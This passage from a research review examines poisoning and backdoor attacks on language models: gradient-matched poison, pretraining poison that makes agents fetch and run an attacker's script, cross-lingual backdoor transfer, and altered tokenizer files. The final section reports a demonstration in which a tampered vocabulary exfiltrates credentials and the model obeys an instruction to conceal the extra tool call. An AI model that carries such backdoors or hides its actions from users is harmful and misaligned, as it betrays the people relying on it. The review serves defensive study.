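In the experiments described so far, the poison contains examples of what the model should learn, so a developer could in principle search for them. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, even though neither appeared in the training data. They intended the method to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on it.

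The method relies on gradients. When a model trains on a text, the gradient gives the direction in which the weights should change. The researchers first computed the gradient *g*<sub>s</sub> that training on the secret itself would produce. They then searched for other text whose gradient *g*<sub>p</sub> points in nearly the same direction, by maximising the cosine of the angle between the two:

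cos(*g*<sub>s</sub>, *g*<sub>p</sub>)

A model that trains on this other text moves towards learning the secret, even though the secret is never in its training data. The search required a trained model of a similar kind.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 5 or 10 billion tokens of educational web text and synthetic text. Less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens were poisoned. They checked how often the tokens of the secret response were among the model's most probable predictions, such as its top 20. For a model that has never seen the poison, a randomly chosen secret token has a 20 in 49,136 chance of being in the top 20, so a few matches are strong evidence that the model trained on the poisoned data. For the largest model, the probability of so many matches by chance was about 10<sup>−55</sup>. This figure measures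 confidence that the model trained on the poisoned data, so it can't be compared with an attack success rate. They didn't test whether the secret survives post-training.

The method has practical weaknesses as an attack. The poison looked like a jumble of words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. The search also requires the victim's tokenizer, because it optimises sequences of token IDs, and Bouaziz and colleagues don't know whether the poison would work with a different one. Even with the right tokenizer, they had to decode and re-encode each secret prompt before using it, because of the multiple tokenizations described in the theory section. Knowing the model's exact size was less important, since poison made with the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on the smallest model than poison made with a model of that smallest size.

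### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent issue a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained Qwen3-style models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, 0.1 per cent of which was poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data to act as agents that write terminal commands, using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

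The researchers compared two styles of poison. In one, invented chats showed an assistant responding to the trigger with the command, much as in Zhang and colleagues' work. In the other, ordinary-looking documents such as change notes and manuals stated as fact that the trigger leads to the command. The documents worked far better. The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help.

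The main result reported by Hu and colleagues, a success rate of about 92 per cent, depends on a generous counting rule. They drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the command. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese press report, correctly notes that 92.7 per cent is therefore not the chance that a single answer contains the command. The paper's appendix also gives the rate for single answers. The table shows both rates for the factual statements after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

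| Trigger | Model size | At least one hit in 32 answers | Hits among single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but the hits aren't spread evenly. If every answer had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of containing the command, 44 per cent of prompts would produce at least one hit in 32 answers. Only 10.5 per cent did, so the hits must be concentrated in certain prompts or training runs. A user who avoids those prompts could repeat a request many times without triggering the backdoor.

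Results also varied widely between training runs with identical settings. With the file-path trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent on the 32-answer measure. The test checked the model's output for the command without running it, but a second model judged that almost all of the commands would have worked.

Clean models never produced the command. Poisoned models almost never did so on ordinary shell tasks without the trigger, and they scored as well as clean models on standard benchmarks. However, these controls do not isolate the effect of the file-path trigger. The prompts that contained the path were requests to set up software, for which downloading a script is a natural response. Hu and colleagues left download and installation requests out of their tests for the rare string because these could act as a trigger on their own. They report no test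 in which the poisoned models received the same setup requests with an unrelated path. Some of the difference between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent may therefore come from the type of request rather than the trigger.

### Number or share

Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents works at every model size, whereas Hu and colleagues found that success rises with model size when the poisoned share is fixed. But in their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.1 per cent was also the same number of poisoned documents for each. Only model size changed, and the larger models learned or kept more of the same poison.

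Souly and colleagues increased model size and the amount of clean text together. Their results would fit together if a larger model learns more from each poisoned document while the extra clean text slightly weakens the effect, keeping the number of poisoned documents needed about the same. They suggest a similar explanation. Dilution appears to be weak, because their smaller models learned the backdoor about equally well with half and with double the usual amount of clean text. Their measure may also hide an effect of model size, because all of their models trained on 250 or more poisoned documents were far above the threshold for success, where differences between sizes are hard to see.

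Hu and colleagues also ran a few tests in which training set size was proportional to model size. These tests could separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They used the rare-string trigger and the same 50,000 poisoned documents. The success rates again measure how often at least one of 32 answers was a hit.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Success after post-training |
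|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

These tests don't establish whether the outcome depends on the number of poisoned documents, their share of the training data or the size of the model. If the number alone decided it, the three success rates should be similar. If the share did, the smallest model should have the highest rate, and if model size did, the largest model should. The results fit none of these patterns. Each row is also a single training run, and runs with identical settings differed so much elsewhere that the 20.8 per cent could be due to chance.

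Hu and colleagues show that 250 documents aren't always enough. In five runs with both triggers, none of the resulting agents ever issued the command. This doesn't refute Souly and colleagues, who planted a simpler behaviour and measured it before any post-training. Hu and colleagues' documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens compared with 1,680. About 2,100 of the short documents contain as many tokens as 250 of the long ones. Even with 2,500 short documents, the success rate after post-training was between 0 and 1.4 per cent, so document length explains only part of the difference.

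Tests on 72 pretrained models and separate fine-tuning experiments provide good evidence that, for simple behaviours, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The number needed varies with the behaviour, the way the poison is written and the training settings. For a behaviour as specific as issuing one command, it may be in the hundreds of thousands, since 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens is about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens.

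### What clean post-training removed

In the agent experiment, the file-path trigger worked much more often after post-training. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models issued the command for 30.2 per cent of prompts with this trigger, again counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. After SFT the figure was 92.0 per cent, probably because the models had learned the chat format used in the test. DPO and reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged, at 91.3 and 92.7 per cent. With the rare string, reinforcement learning reduced the rate slightly, from 13.8 to 10.5 per cent. A developer who tests a model only after pretraining could therefore miss a backdoor that works in the finished product.

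The German backdoor in Pythia was much less durable. At least 1,700 further training steps on clean web text gradually lowered its success rate, and 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers brought it almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut it to below 30 per cent. But this test was easy for the defender, because the examples targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know. Souly and colleagues didn't put their gibberish models through post-training, so it is unknown whether the effect of those 250 documents survives it.

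The only attack by Zhang and colleagues that clearly failed was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, which safety training directly opposes. This suggests that post-training mainly removes what its examples contradict. Zhang and colleagues instead note that the models answered triggered harmful requests incoherently, so they may never have seen enough poison to learn the behaviour properly. Hu and colleagues propose that clean chats overwrite poison written as chats, while false statements remain because nothing in post-training corrects them. That would explain why their invented chats had a success rate of only 3.2 per cent, against 92.7 per cent for the statements.

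Neither idea accounts for the results of Graf and colleagues. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as one car maker over another, and then fine-tuned them on general chat and safety examples. The smallest model kept only about 40 per cent of the planted bias, and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent, even though the fine-tuning examples are unlikely to contradict a preference for a car maker. Larger models lost more of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. Less exposure to poison doesn't explain this, because the poisoned share of the text was the same for every size and the larger models trained on more text, so they trained on more poisoned tokens in total.

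The experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers, while Hu and colleagues looked for a command in the output. The poison for each pair of companies came from only 40 short texts, whereas Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics in 50 styles. Poison from varied documents may be harder to remove, but nobody has tested that by changing only the variety, so it isn't yet safe to assume that larger models either keep or lose pretraining poison.

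### Larger models, filters and tokenizers

The largest of these models has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while commercial models are trained on trillions. If the trends continue, planting a constant number of documents would become ever easier for an attacker, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. But their trend is based on three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They also point out that many developers now add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and no one knows how that stage affects poisoning.

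Most of the experiments also leave out filtering. Zhang, Souly, Hu and their colleagues all put the poison directly into the training data, so their success rates apply only to documents that have already passed the filters. If a filter lets through one planted page in 18, as in the comment study, an attacker who needs 250 documents has to plant 4,500. Gibberish could get through far less often, but Souly and colleagues didn't run their documents through a filter. The factual statements that worked best for Hu and colleagues read like normal technical writing, which probably makes them harder to catch, though this wasn't tested either. Nearly all the training text was English, so these experiments provide little evidence about poison in other languages or how it might spread between them.

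None of the attacks changed the vocabulary. Bouaziz and colleagues used the existing SmolLM tokenizer, Hu and colleagues used one tokenizer for all three model sizes, and the Pythia experiments kept Pythia's tokenizer. Souly and colleagues don't name the tokenizer of the models they trained from scratch. They made their gibberish from random tokens in an OpenAI vocabulary, but added it to the training data as ordinary text. The results therefore provide no evidence about planted or displaced tokens. They do show that an attacker can plant a backdoor without giving the trigger its own token, since the models learned triggers made up of several words or a whole family of file paths.

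A simple backdoor seems to need about the same number of poisoned documents however large the model's training corpus is, whereas the number of copies needed to plant a token grows with the size of the tokenizer's training sample.

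## Training experiments: how poison in one language affects others

An attacker may find a small language easier to poison than English, because fewer developers can read the text and the filters work less well. The attack would affect many more people if the planted behaviour also appeared in languages the attacker hadn't poisoned. At least three studies have tested whether this happens by poisoning fine-tuning data. Another poisoned the training data of translation models, some of which the researchers trained from scratch. No published experiment seems to have poisoned one language in the pretraining data of a large multilingual language model, so the evidence about pretraining comes from tests with harmless text. The German-switching backdoor in Pythia didn't test whether poison spreads between languages, because the poisoned texts themselves contained the German.

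### How a planted link could cross over

The link between a trigger and its planted behaviour could carry over to a second language in two ways. If the trigger is a name or word spelled the same in both languages, its tokens are also the same. A translated trigger has different tokens, so the link can carry over only if the network's later layers represent both versions similarly. Multilingual models do this to some extent, which is why a model that learns a task in English can often do it in French. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer.

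Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, describe how an identical spelling could carry poison between languages. They write the probability that a model translates a word as *t* as

p(*t* | *s*, *c*, *l*)

Here *s* is the source token, *c* the context and *l* a tag that marks the input language. Normally *c* and *l* help the model distinguish words that two languages spell alike. With enough poison, *s* alone predicts the planted translation so well that the model may learn to ignore *c* and *l*. The planted translation can then appear in any language that uses *s*.

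### Poisoned sentence pairs in machine translation

Wang and colleagues trained models to translate between English and five South East Asian languages, using a shared vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They put poison only into the Malay–Javanese sentence pairs, then tested other directions, mainly Indonesian to English. Malay and Indonesian are closely related and share many words. In the paper's illustration, the model translates the word for tea, which is the same in both languages, as "coffee".

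The poison took three forms: ordinary sentence pairs with the trigger and the planted word inserted, sentence pairs in which the planted word replaced the correct translation of a word already there, and whole Indonesian–English sentence pairs placed in the Malay–Javanese data. An attack succeeded if the planted word appeared in the translation of a Wikipedia sentence containing the trigger. The table gives the results for models trained from scratch.

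| Poison in the Malay–Javanese data | Success, Malay to Javanese | Success, Indonesian to Javanese | Success, Indonesian to English | Poison that passed a language filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 17.7% | 22.1% | 13.8% | 76.1% |
| Replaced translations | 39.8% | 34.3% | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Misfiled Indonesian–English pairs | 27.4% | 16.7% | 19.9% | 50.7% |

The paper's headline figure, a success rate of about 20 per cent in a language pair that the attacker did not tamper with, matches the result for the misfiled sentences. But these were Indonesian–English sentences under the wrong label, so the model had seen the poison in the same languages where it later appeared. The other two methods test transfer better, and their success rate was about 13 per cent. For those two methods, fine-tuning an existing translation model gave almost the same rates as training a new one.

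Malay to English was less affected than Indonesian to English, with Malay figures of 4.8 per cent for inserted words and 3.7 per cent for replaced translations. The poisoned sentences were in Malay, so this is surprising if the poison spreads through the source word. But the Malay figures are averages over six attacks and the Indonesian ones over eight, so some of the difference may come from the choice of words.

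The filters gave little protection. A standard test of whether two sentences are translations of each other accepted more than 90 per cent of the poison made by each method. Inserting random words raised the similarity score in the low-resource pair but not in a high-resource pair. Translation quality on clean sentences hardly changed.

### TuBA: translated triggers in chat models

A translated trigger is a harder test, because the model cannot rely on identical tokens. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on instruction tuning, the fine-tuning stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Their main model was the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples in each of twelve languages and poisoned 20 per cent of the examples in one or two of those languages. Each poisoned example paired a request ending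 in an innocuous sentence, the trigger, with an answer that showed the planted behaviour. For testing, they translated the trigger into the language of each request.

Poisoning one language had uneven effects on the others. Poisoning one European and one Asian language together was much more effective. The table shows the results for Spanish and Indonesian, averaged over the unpoisoned languages. BLOOM's pretraining data included English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, but not German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai.

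| Planted behaviour | Success in the five languages BLOOM was pretrained on | Success in the five it was not pretrained on |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with a fixed hateful sentence | 96.4% | 11.5% |
| Refusing in English | 99.6% | 39.8% |
| Refusing in the language of the request | 85.3% | 12.7% |
| Naming a defunct airline | 99.1% | 1.2% |

Similarity between languages doesn't explain this pattern. Chinese is very different from both Spanish and Indonesian, yet the attacks succeeded there in at least 92 per cent of tests. The hateful sentence never appeared in German, although German is related to Spanish. He and colleagues attribute the difference to BLOOM's pretraining, which is convincing because fine-tuning gave every language the same number of examples. A backdoor seems to transfer well only between languages the model was pretrained on.

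With 5 per cent of the examples in each of the two languages poisoned, the average success rate across all twelve languages was still above 65 per cent for English refusals and above 40 per cent for two of the other behaviours. An English trigger inserted into requests in every language worked better than translated triggers, raising the average to over 95 per cent for every behaviour except refusals in the language of the request. Identical tokens therefore help the attack but aren't necessary. Even a topic can serve as a trigger. With sport as the trigger, BLOOM produced the hateful sentence in 78 per cent of German tests and 98.5 per cent of Japanese ones. Oddly, the rate in Indonesian, one of the poisoned languages, was only 9 per cent.

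GPT-4o had the highest rates. After fine-tuning on French examples alone, again with 20 per cent poison, it refused an average of 99.5 per cent of triggered requests across the twelve languages. With Chinese examples alone, the average was 99.7 per cent. The paper also reports an average of 99 per cent across 26 languages, but this result is weaker than it sounds because only the language of the answer changed, while the request and the trigger stayed in the poisoned language.

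Larger versions of BLOOM were more vulnerable than smaller ones, but the pattern was less clear across model families. Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English, averaged 95 per cent across three attacks. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, stayed below 12 per cent for the hateful sentence and for English refusals. This was partly because the researchers initially counted only English output, while Llama 3 tended to answer in the language of the request. Its rates rose when they counted those answers too, but remained below the other models' rates.

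To explain the transfer, He and colleagues compared the model's internal states at the last token of each request. In unpoisoned languages, requests that triggered the backdoor produced states more similar to those of the poisoned requests than requests that failed to trigger it. This is consistent with shared representations but doesn't prove them. The model is about to begin its answer at the last token, so requests that lead to the same answer would probably produce similar states anyway.

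Only one of four defences stopped the attack. Removing suspicious words from the input reduced the average success rate for the hateful sentence from 61.6 to 51.9 per cent. Further fine-tuning on 6,000 clean examples, 500 in each language, reduced it to 53.9 per cent, and a method that searches for backdoors in the model's internal vectors reduced it to 54.7 per cent. CleanGen, which compares the model's output with that of a second model, reduced it to zero, but it needs a second model without a backdoor. When the researchers used a second model with a different backdoor, that backdoor's behaviour appeared in more than half of the relevant tests.

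All of these models predate 2025, so the rates describe older models and are not estimates for current ones.

### A rare string in a toxicity classifier

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, kept the trigger the same in every language. They fine-tuned three models released in 2024 to rate the toxicity of texts in English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. They used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of additional weights. In one language, they added a rare letter string to neutral sentences and labelled those sentences toxic. The poison made up 2.5, 3.3 or 4.2 per cent of the training examples.

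The paper reports average success rates of 71.6 per cent for Gemma, 18.4 for Llama 3.1 and 13.5 for Aya Expanse at the middle level of poison. These averages include the poisoned language, so they overstate the transfer. The paper's figures give the following averages for the other five languages.

| Model | 2.5% poison | 3.3% poison | 4.2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (7 billion parameters) | 57.8% | 66.4% | 13.8% |
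| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 4.0% | 10.9% | 8.6% |
| Aya Expanse (8 billion) | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Aya Expanse's results are the most surprising of the three, because its developers built it for multilingual use. A backdoor planted in one language worked in that language but almost never transferred to others. Gemma's results are also hard to explain. With the most poison, the backdoor still worked in 72 to 100 per cent of tests in the poisoned language, but it hardly transferred unless that language was Portuguese. The model may have begun to treat the poisoned language as a sign of toxicity, since its accuracy on clean text in that language also fell. But accuracy fell in Portuguese too, and the backdoor still transferred from there. The tables don't include the variation across repeated runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

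Poisoning Hindi, the less common language, barely affected Gemma's other languages at the two lower levels, with success rates of 2 per cent or less. But poisoning English made the trigger work in over 92 per cent of Hindi tests.

Beniwal and colleagues also tried the trigger in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and concluded that script makes little difference, but their tables suggest otherwise. The results for the two spellings are almost identical except on Hindi test text, so it seems that only the Hindi tests used the new spelling. In those tests, the attack's success rate on Gemma after English poisoning at the middle level fell from 92.6 to 0.4 per cent. If this reading is right, the backdoor depended on the exact tokens, and the same sounds written in another script did not activate it.

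### The 2026 re-test and its missing trigger

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested TuBA again on smaller models. (This is not the team behind the 2021 lookalike experiment.) They poisoned either English or Chinese data to try to make the models mention a restaurant chain. They either inserted the phrase at a random point in an existing answer or had GPT-5.1 rewrite the answer around it. Two poisoned languages, two kinds of poison, three models and two unpoisoned languages for each gave 24 tests of transfer, and the success rate was 0 per cent in all of them.

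| | He and colleagues, main two-language test | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion; Qwen3, 4 billion |
| Training | Three passes, learning rate 0.00002 | The same |
| Poisoned languages | Spanish and Indonesian together | English or Chinese alone |
| Poisoned examples | 2,000 of 60,000 | 200 of 6,000 |
| Trigger | A sentence at the end of the request | None described |
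| Position of the brand name | Start of the answer | Random, or worked into a rewritten answer |

The training settings and the poisoned share, 3.3 per cent, are the same, so neither explains the gap. Li and colleagues suggest that small models don't align their languages well enough for a backdoor to transfer. He and colleagues' results partly support this, since the attack was weaker in smaller versions of BLOOM but didn't disappear. For refusals in the language of the request, the success rate averaged 57 per cent across all twelve languages at 7.1 billion parameters and a little over half that at 560 million. Even if the attack worked every time in both poisoned languages, the smallest model, which is smaller than any in the re-test, must have averaged at least 14 per cent in the other ten.

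The lack of a trigger is probably more important. Without one, a model has no cue for when to mention the restaurant, so it has to learn to do so at random in a few of its answers. In other experiments in the same paper, a method without a trigger made the same three models name a brand in 4 to 7.4 per cent of answers, although 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned. When the poison tied a piece of code to a topic, the models produced that code in 64 to 72 per cent of relevant answers with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

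In the re-test, English poison barely worked even in English. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model mentioned the restaurant in 0.7 or 1.0 per cent of its English answers, depending on how the researchers wrote the poison. That left almost no effect to transfer to other languages, and zero hits in 300 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent. Chinese poison worked much better in Chinese, so its failure to spread is more informative. But it planted the Chinese form of the phrase, which a model would be unlikely to use when answering in French. He and colleagues, by contrast, planted the same brand name in every language.

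The re-test also used a tenth as many poisoned examples, which may matter even when the share is the same, given Souly and colleagues' results. But BLOOM learned several of its backdoors from only 500 examples in total. The re-test therefore shows that a weak attack on small models does not spread, but it doesn't refute TuBA. A fair test would give the same models a translated trigger and enough poison to work reliably in the original language. Two of the re-test's three models also date from 2024, so it gives little evidence on whether newer models are safer.

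### How well facts transfer in pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned its languages, whereas in pretraining the model has to connect the languages while it learns the planted material. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how well models do this. They invented 2,048 harmless facts about things such as imaginary companies and put texts about them into the pretraining data. Each fact appeared between 0 and 1,000 times in each language. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions in both languages.

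They fitted the accuracy on a fact in language A to the number of times it had appeared in each language:

accuracy<sub>A</sub> = α + β<sub>A</sub>N<sub>A</sub> + β<sub>B</sub>N<sub>B</sub>

N<sub>A</sub> and N<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of mentions in languages A and B, and each β is the gain in accuracy per mention. The transfer score is 100 × β<sub>B</sub>/β<sub>A</sub>, averaged over both directions. A score of 100 means a mention in the other language raises accuracy as much as one in the language of the question.

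For models with 360 million parameters, the score was 0.9 per cent for English and Arabic and 1.9 per cent for English and Russian. It reached 5.9 per cent at 7 billion parameters, so one English mention was still equivalent to about 17 mentions in the other language.

To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that every token had a different ID in the second. The score was −2.6 per cent, effectively zero. Forcing the model to share half of each embedding between the copies raised the score to 82.7 per cent, while sharing a fifth gave only 8.6 per cent. For real English and Arabic, replacing Arabic words with English equivalents before training raised the score from 0.9 to 12.6 per cent. Shared tokens help, but other differences between the languages still limit transfer.

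These results suggest that an attacker who plants a false claim in Arabic web text would have little influence on what a model says in English, though this is an extrapolation because the experiment contained no poison or triggers. It also paired English only with languages in other scripts. Spanish or Dutch might pass on more to English because they share many more tokens with it. Knowledge of grammar also seems to transfer only weakly from a model's first language to its second, according to *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026).

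These results contradict TuBA less than they seem to. A model may find it easier to extend a general habit, such as refusing after a certain kind of sentence, than to recall an isolated fact in another language. BLOOM and GPT-4o had also finished pretraining before the attack. No experiment has planted the same backdoor both during and after pretraining, so these explanations remain guesses.

### Whether shared tokens are harmful in themselves

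If shared tokens can carry poison, a developer might want to give each language its own tokens. Unrelated words that share a token might also confuse a model without any attack. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, tested the effect of sharing tokens by pretraining 24 small models, each on English and one other language. For each of six language pairs, one model shared all tokens that occur in both languages, one shared only the half with the most similar meanings, one shared only the half with the least similar meanings, and one shared none. All the models split the text the same way.

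They then fine-tuned the models on English examples of a reasoning task and tested them in the other language. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing is right about 33 per cent of the time.

| Second language | All shared | Similar meanings shared | Dissimilar meanings shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
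| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Every kind of token sharing worked better than no sharing, even when the shared tokens had unrelated meanings. Accuracy in English, the larger language, differed by less than three points between the models in each pair, so sharing didn't noticeably harm it. Results for question answering were similar. In Spanish, the model that shared all its tokens gave the exact answer to 36.5 per cent of questions, compared with 0.6 per cent for the model that shared none.

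These tests measure transfer, not general ability, so a model with separate tokens might do well in Spanish if its developers fine-tuned it in Spanish. There are also signs that sharing tokens causes interference. In Turkish, the model that shared all overlapping tokens scored almost seven points lower than the one that shared only tokens with similar meanings. When the only shared tokens were those with unrelated meanings, Kallini and colleagues found that the model represented unrelated words in the more distant language pairs as similar just because they shared a token.

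Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, looked at individual words in Dutch and English. Some, such as "winter", mean the same in both languages. Others are false friends, such as "brand", which is Dutch for fire. The researchers trained four small models that differed in which of these words shared an embedding. They then measured how predictable each word was in a sentence using surprisal, −log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the probability the model gave the word. They compared each word with a control word of similar frequency that exists in only one of the languages.

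People who speak both languages read false friends more slowly than control words, or equally fast. In the models, however, a false friend became easier to predict than its control when it shared one embedding across the languages. Škrjanec and colleagues attribute this to frequency, because a shared embedding is trained on both languages, and found no effect of whether the meanings matched. The tests used only 32 pairs of sentences for false friends and measured how well the model predicted the word, not whether it understood it. The model could still carry over the wrong meaning, since sharing an embedding did make a false friend's internal representations in the two languages more similar.

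These experiments count against the general claim that shared-word collisions degrade multilingual models. At most, they suggest that sharing words modestly reduces performance in some language pairs, and the benefits of sharing usually outweigh that loss. They do not cover other kinds of collision, such as lossy encodings. Separate vocabularies might stop some poison from spreading between languages, but Gaber and colleagues' evidence suggests they would also block useful knowledge. Measuring that trade-off would require poisoning one language during pretraining and varying how many tokens it shares with the others.

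## Demonstrations: altered tokenizer files and transplanted tokens

The training experiments changed what a model learned but not its vocabulary. Other researchers have instead taken finished models and changed the tokenizer file or added one new token, leaving the network's weights as they were. These attacks need no poisoned training data and little computing power, but they require access that someone who can only post on the web doesn't have.

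### What the model reads and what its output becomes

In the notation of the theory section, with *f* for the network that sits between the encoder τ and the decoder κ, a user's text *x* leads to the answer

*y* = κ(*f*(τ(*x*)))

An encoding attack changes τ, so the network answers a different question from the one the user asked. A decoding attack changes κ, so the network answers the right question but the user receives a different answer from the one it produced. Suppose a tokenizer confuses "nine" with "ten", and the user tells the model that the ferry leaves at nine.

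| What the attacker changes | "When does the ferry leave?" | "It is eight. How many hours do I have?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nine | one |
| Encoding only | ten | two |
| Decoding only | ten | one |
| Both | nine | two |

Swapping the IDs of two words in the tokenizer file produces the last row, because the altered file still decodes every encoded text back to the original, as the theory section noted. A user who asks the model to repeat or summarise a text sees nothing wrong, and only answers that depend on the meaning of either swapped word are false.

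NVIDIA points out that common software doesn't check whether each string has its own ID and each ID its own string. An altered file can therefore give two strings the same ID. This is the lossy encoding described in the theory section, and it leaves undefined which of the two strings the software prints. An altered file can also make two IDs decode to the same string, which helps an attacker make the printed text match what the user typed. In NVIDIA's example, the altered file reverses the meaning of an access rule before the model reads it. If the operator logs only text, the log shows the correct rule followed by a decision that seems inexplicable.

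NVIDIA's post explains a mechanism but gives no success rates. The tokenizer's behavior needs little measurement, since the wrong ID reaches the model every time. How often the model's answer changes depends on how much the answer relies on the altered word. The first experiments on this effect date from 2023.

### A backdoor without training

*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* claims to be the first study of this risk. The researchers downloaded public models for three tasks, replaced only the tokenizers and tested two methods. One method, substitution, gives a chosen word the ID of another word, such as one with the opposite meaning. To replace a group of similar words, they collected tokens whose embeddings were close to that of an opposite word, then paired them with the originals to maximize the total distance within the pairs.

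Insertion keeps the chosen word but makes the model read an extra word before or after it. A tokenizer file has no direct way to add a word, so the attack splits the chosen word into fragments and gives one fragment the ID of the extra word.

| Task | Models | Success with substitution | Success with insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 78–87% | 70–97% |
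| Finding names in news reports | BERT, GPT-2, ALBERT | 100% | 80–92% |
| Translating English into German | BERT2BERT, mBART-50, T5 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the models were faithfully processing what the tokenizer gave them. With substitution, the model never sees the name it is supposed to find, so it is almost certain to miss it. In translation, the researchers counted an attack as successful when the planted change appeared in the output and the rest of the sentence stayed much the same. For example, the insertion attack put an insult before a politician's name, and the models translated the insult with the rest of the sentence.

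The results for reviews are more informative, because a sentence usually contains other clues to its tone. Reversing one or two words of praise changed the classification in about four cases out of five. However, every success rate on the film-review set is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that only 32 test sentences contained a trigger. The range from 78 to 84 per cent for substitution on that set would then amount to a difference of two sentences, too small to rank the models.

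Substitution barely affected text without the chosen words. The accuracy measure for reviews fell by an average of 0.7 points, and translations didn't change at all. Insertion did more damage to reviews and finding names because other words share the fragments that the attack reuses. With three inserted words, the score for finding names fell by up to 4 points, and on reviews three words often worked less well than two.

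All these models are small by current standards, and each did a single task. The attack can make a model mistake one word for another, but it can't teach the model a new behaviour, such as issuing a particular command. This limit matters less for a decoding attack, because the model doesn't have to produce the harmful text itself.

### Altered output from a tool-using model

Many current models can use tools by writing a structured request, known as a tool call, that other software carries out, for example by opening a web page or running a command. That software acts on the decoded text before any person reads it. In May 2026, Divyanshu demonstrated three attacks on such a model, each of which changed a single entry in the vocabulary of Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft.

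In the first demonstration, every web address that the model wrote led through a server the attacker controlled. The server could record the request and pass it on, so the user still got the expected page. The second demonstration turned a harmless command into a destructive one before it reached the program that ran it. In the third, every legitimate tool call was accompanied by a second one, which sent access keys and other credentials from the machine to the attacker. The attacker's server replied with an instruction not to mention the second call, and the model followed the instruction.

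That instruction was useful because a decoding attack is hard to confine. The altered entry changes the token everywhere it appears, including in replies to the user and in tool calls. In the second demonstration, the model's report of success contained the destructive command, so an attentive user could have noticed it, but only after the damage was done.

The attack also fails if the model doesn't produce the token whose entry was altered, which can happen because a model can write the same text with different tokens. Divyanshu says the target must be a string that the model produces predictably, but reports neither the number of trials nor a failure rate.

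The attack works with three common file formats. Models in the SafeTensors and ONNX formats can load a separate tokenizer file through Hugging Face's software. A GGUF file, widely used to run compressed models on one's own hardware, contains both the vocabulary and the weights, and the same kind of change works there.

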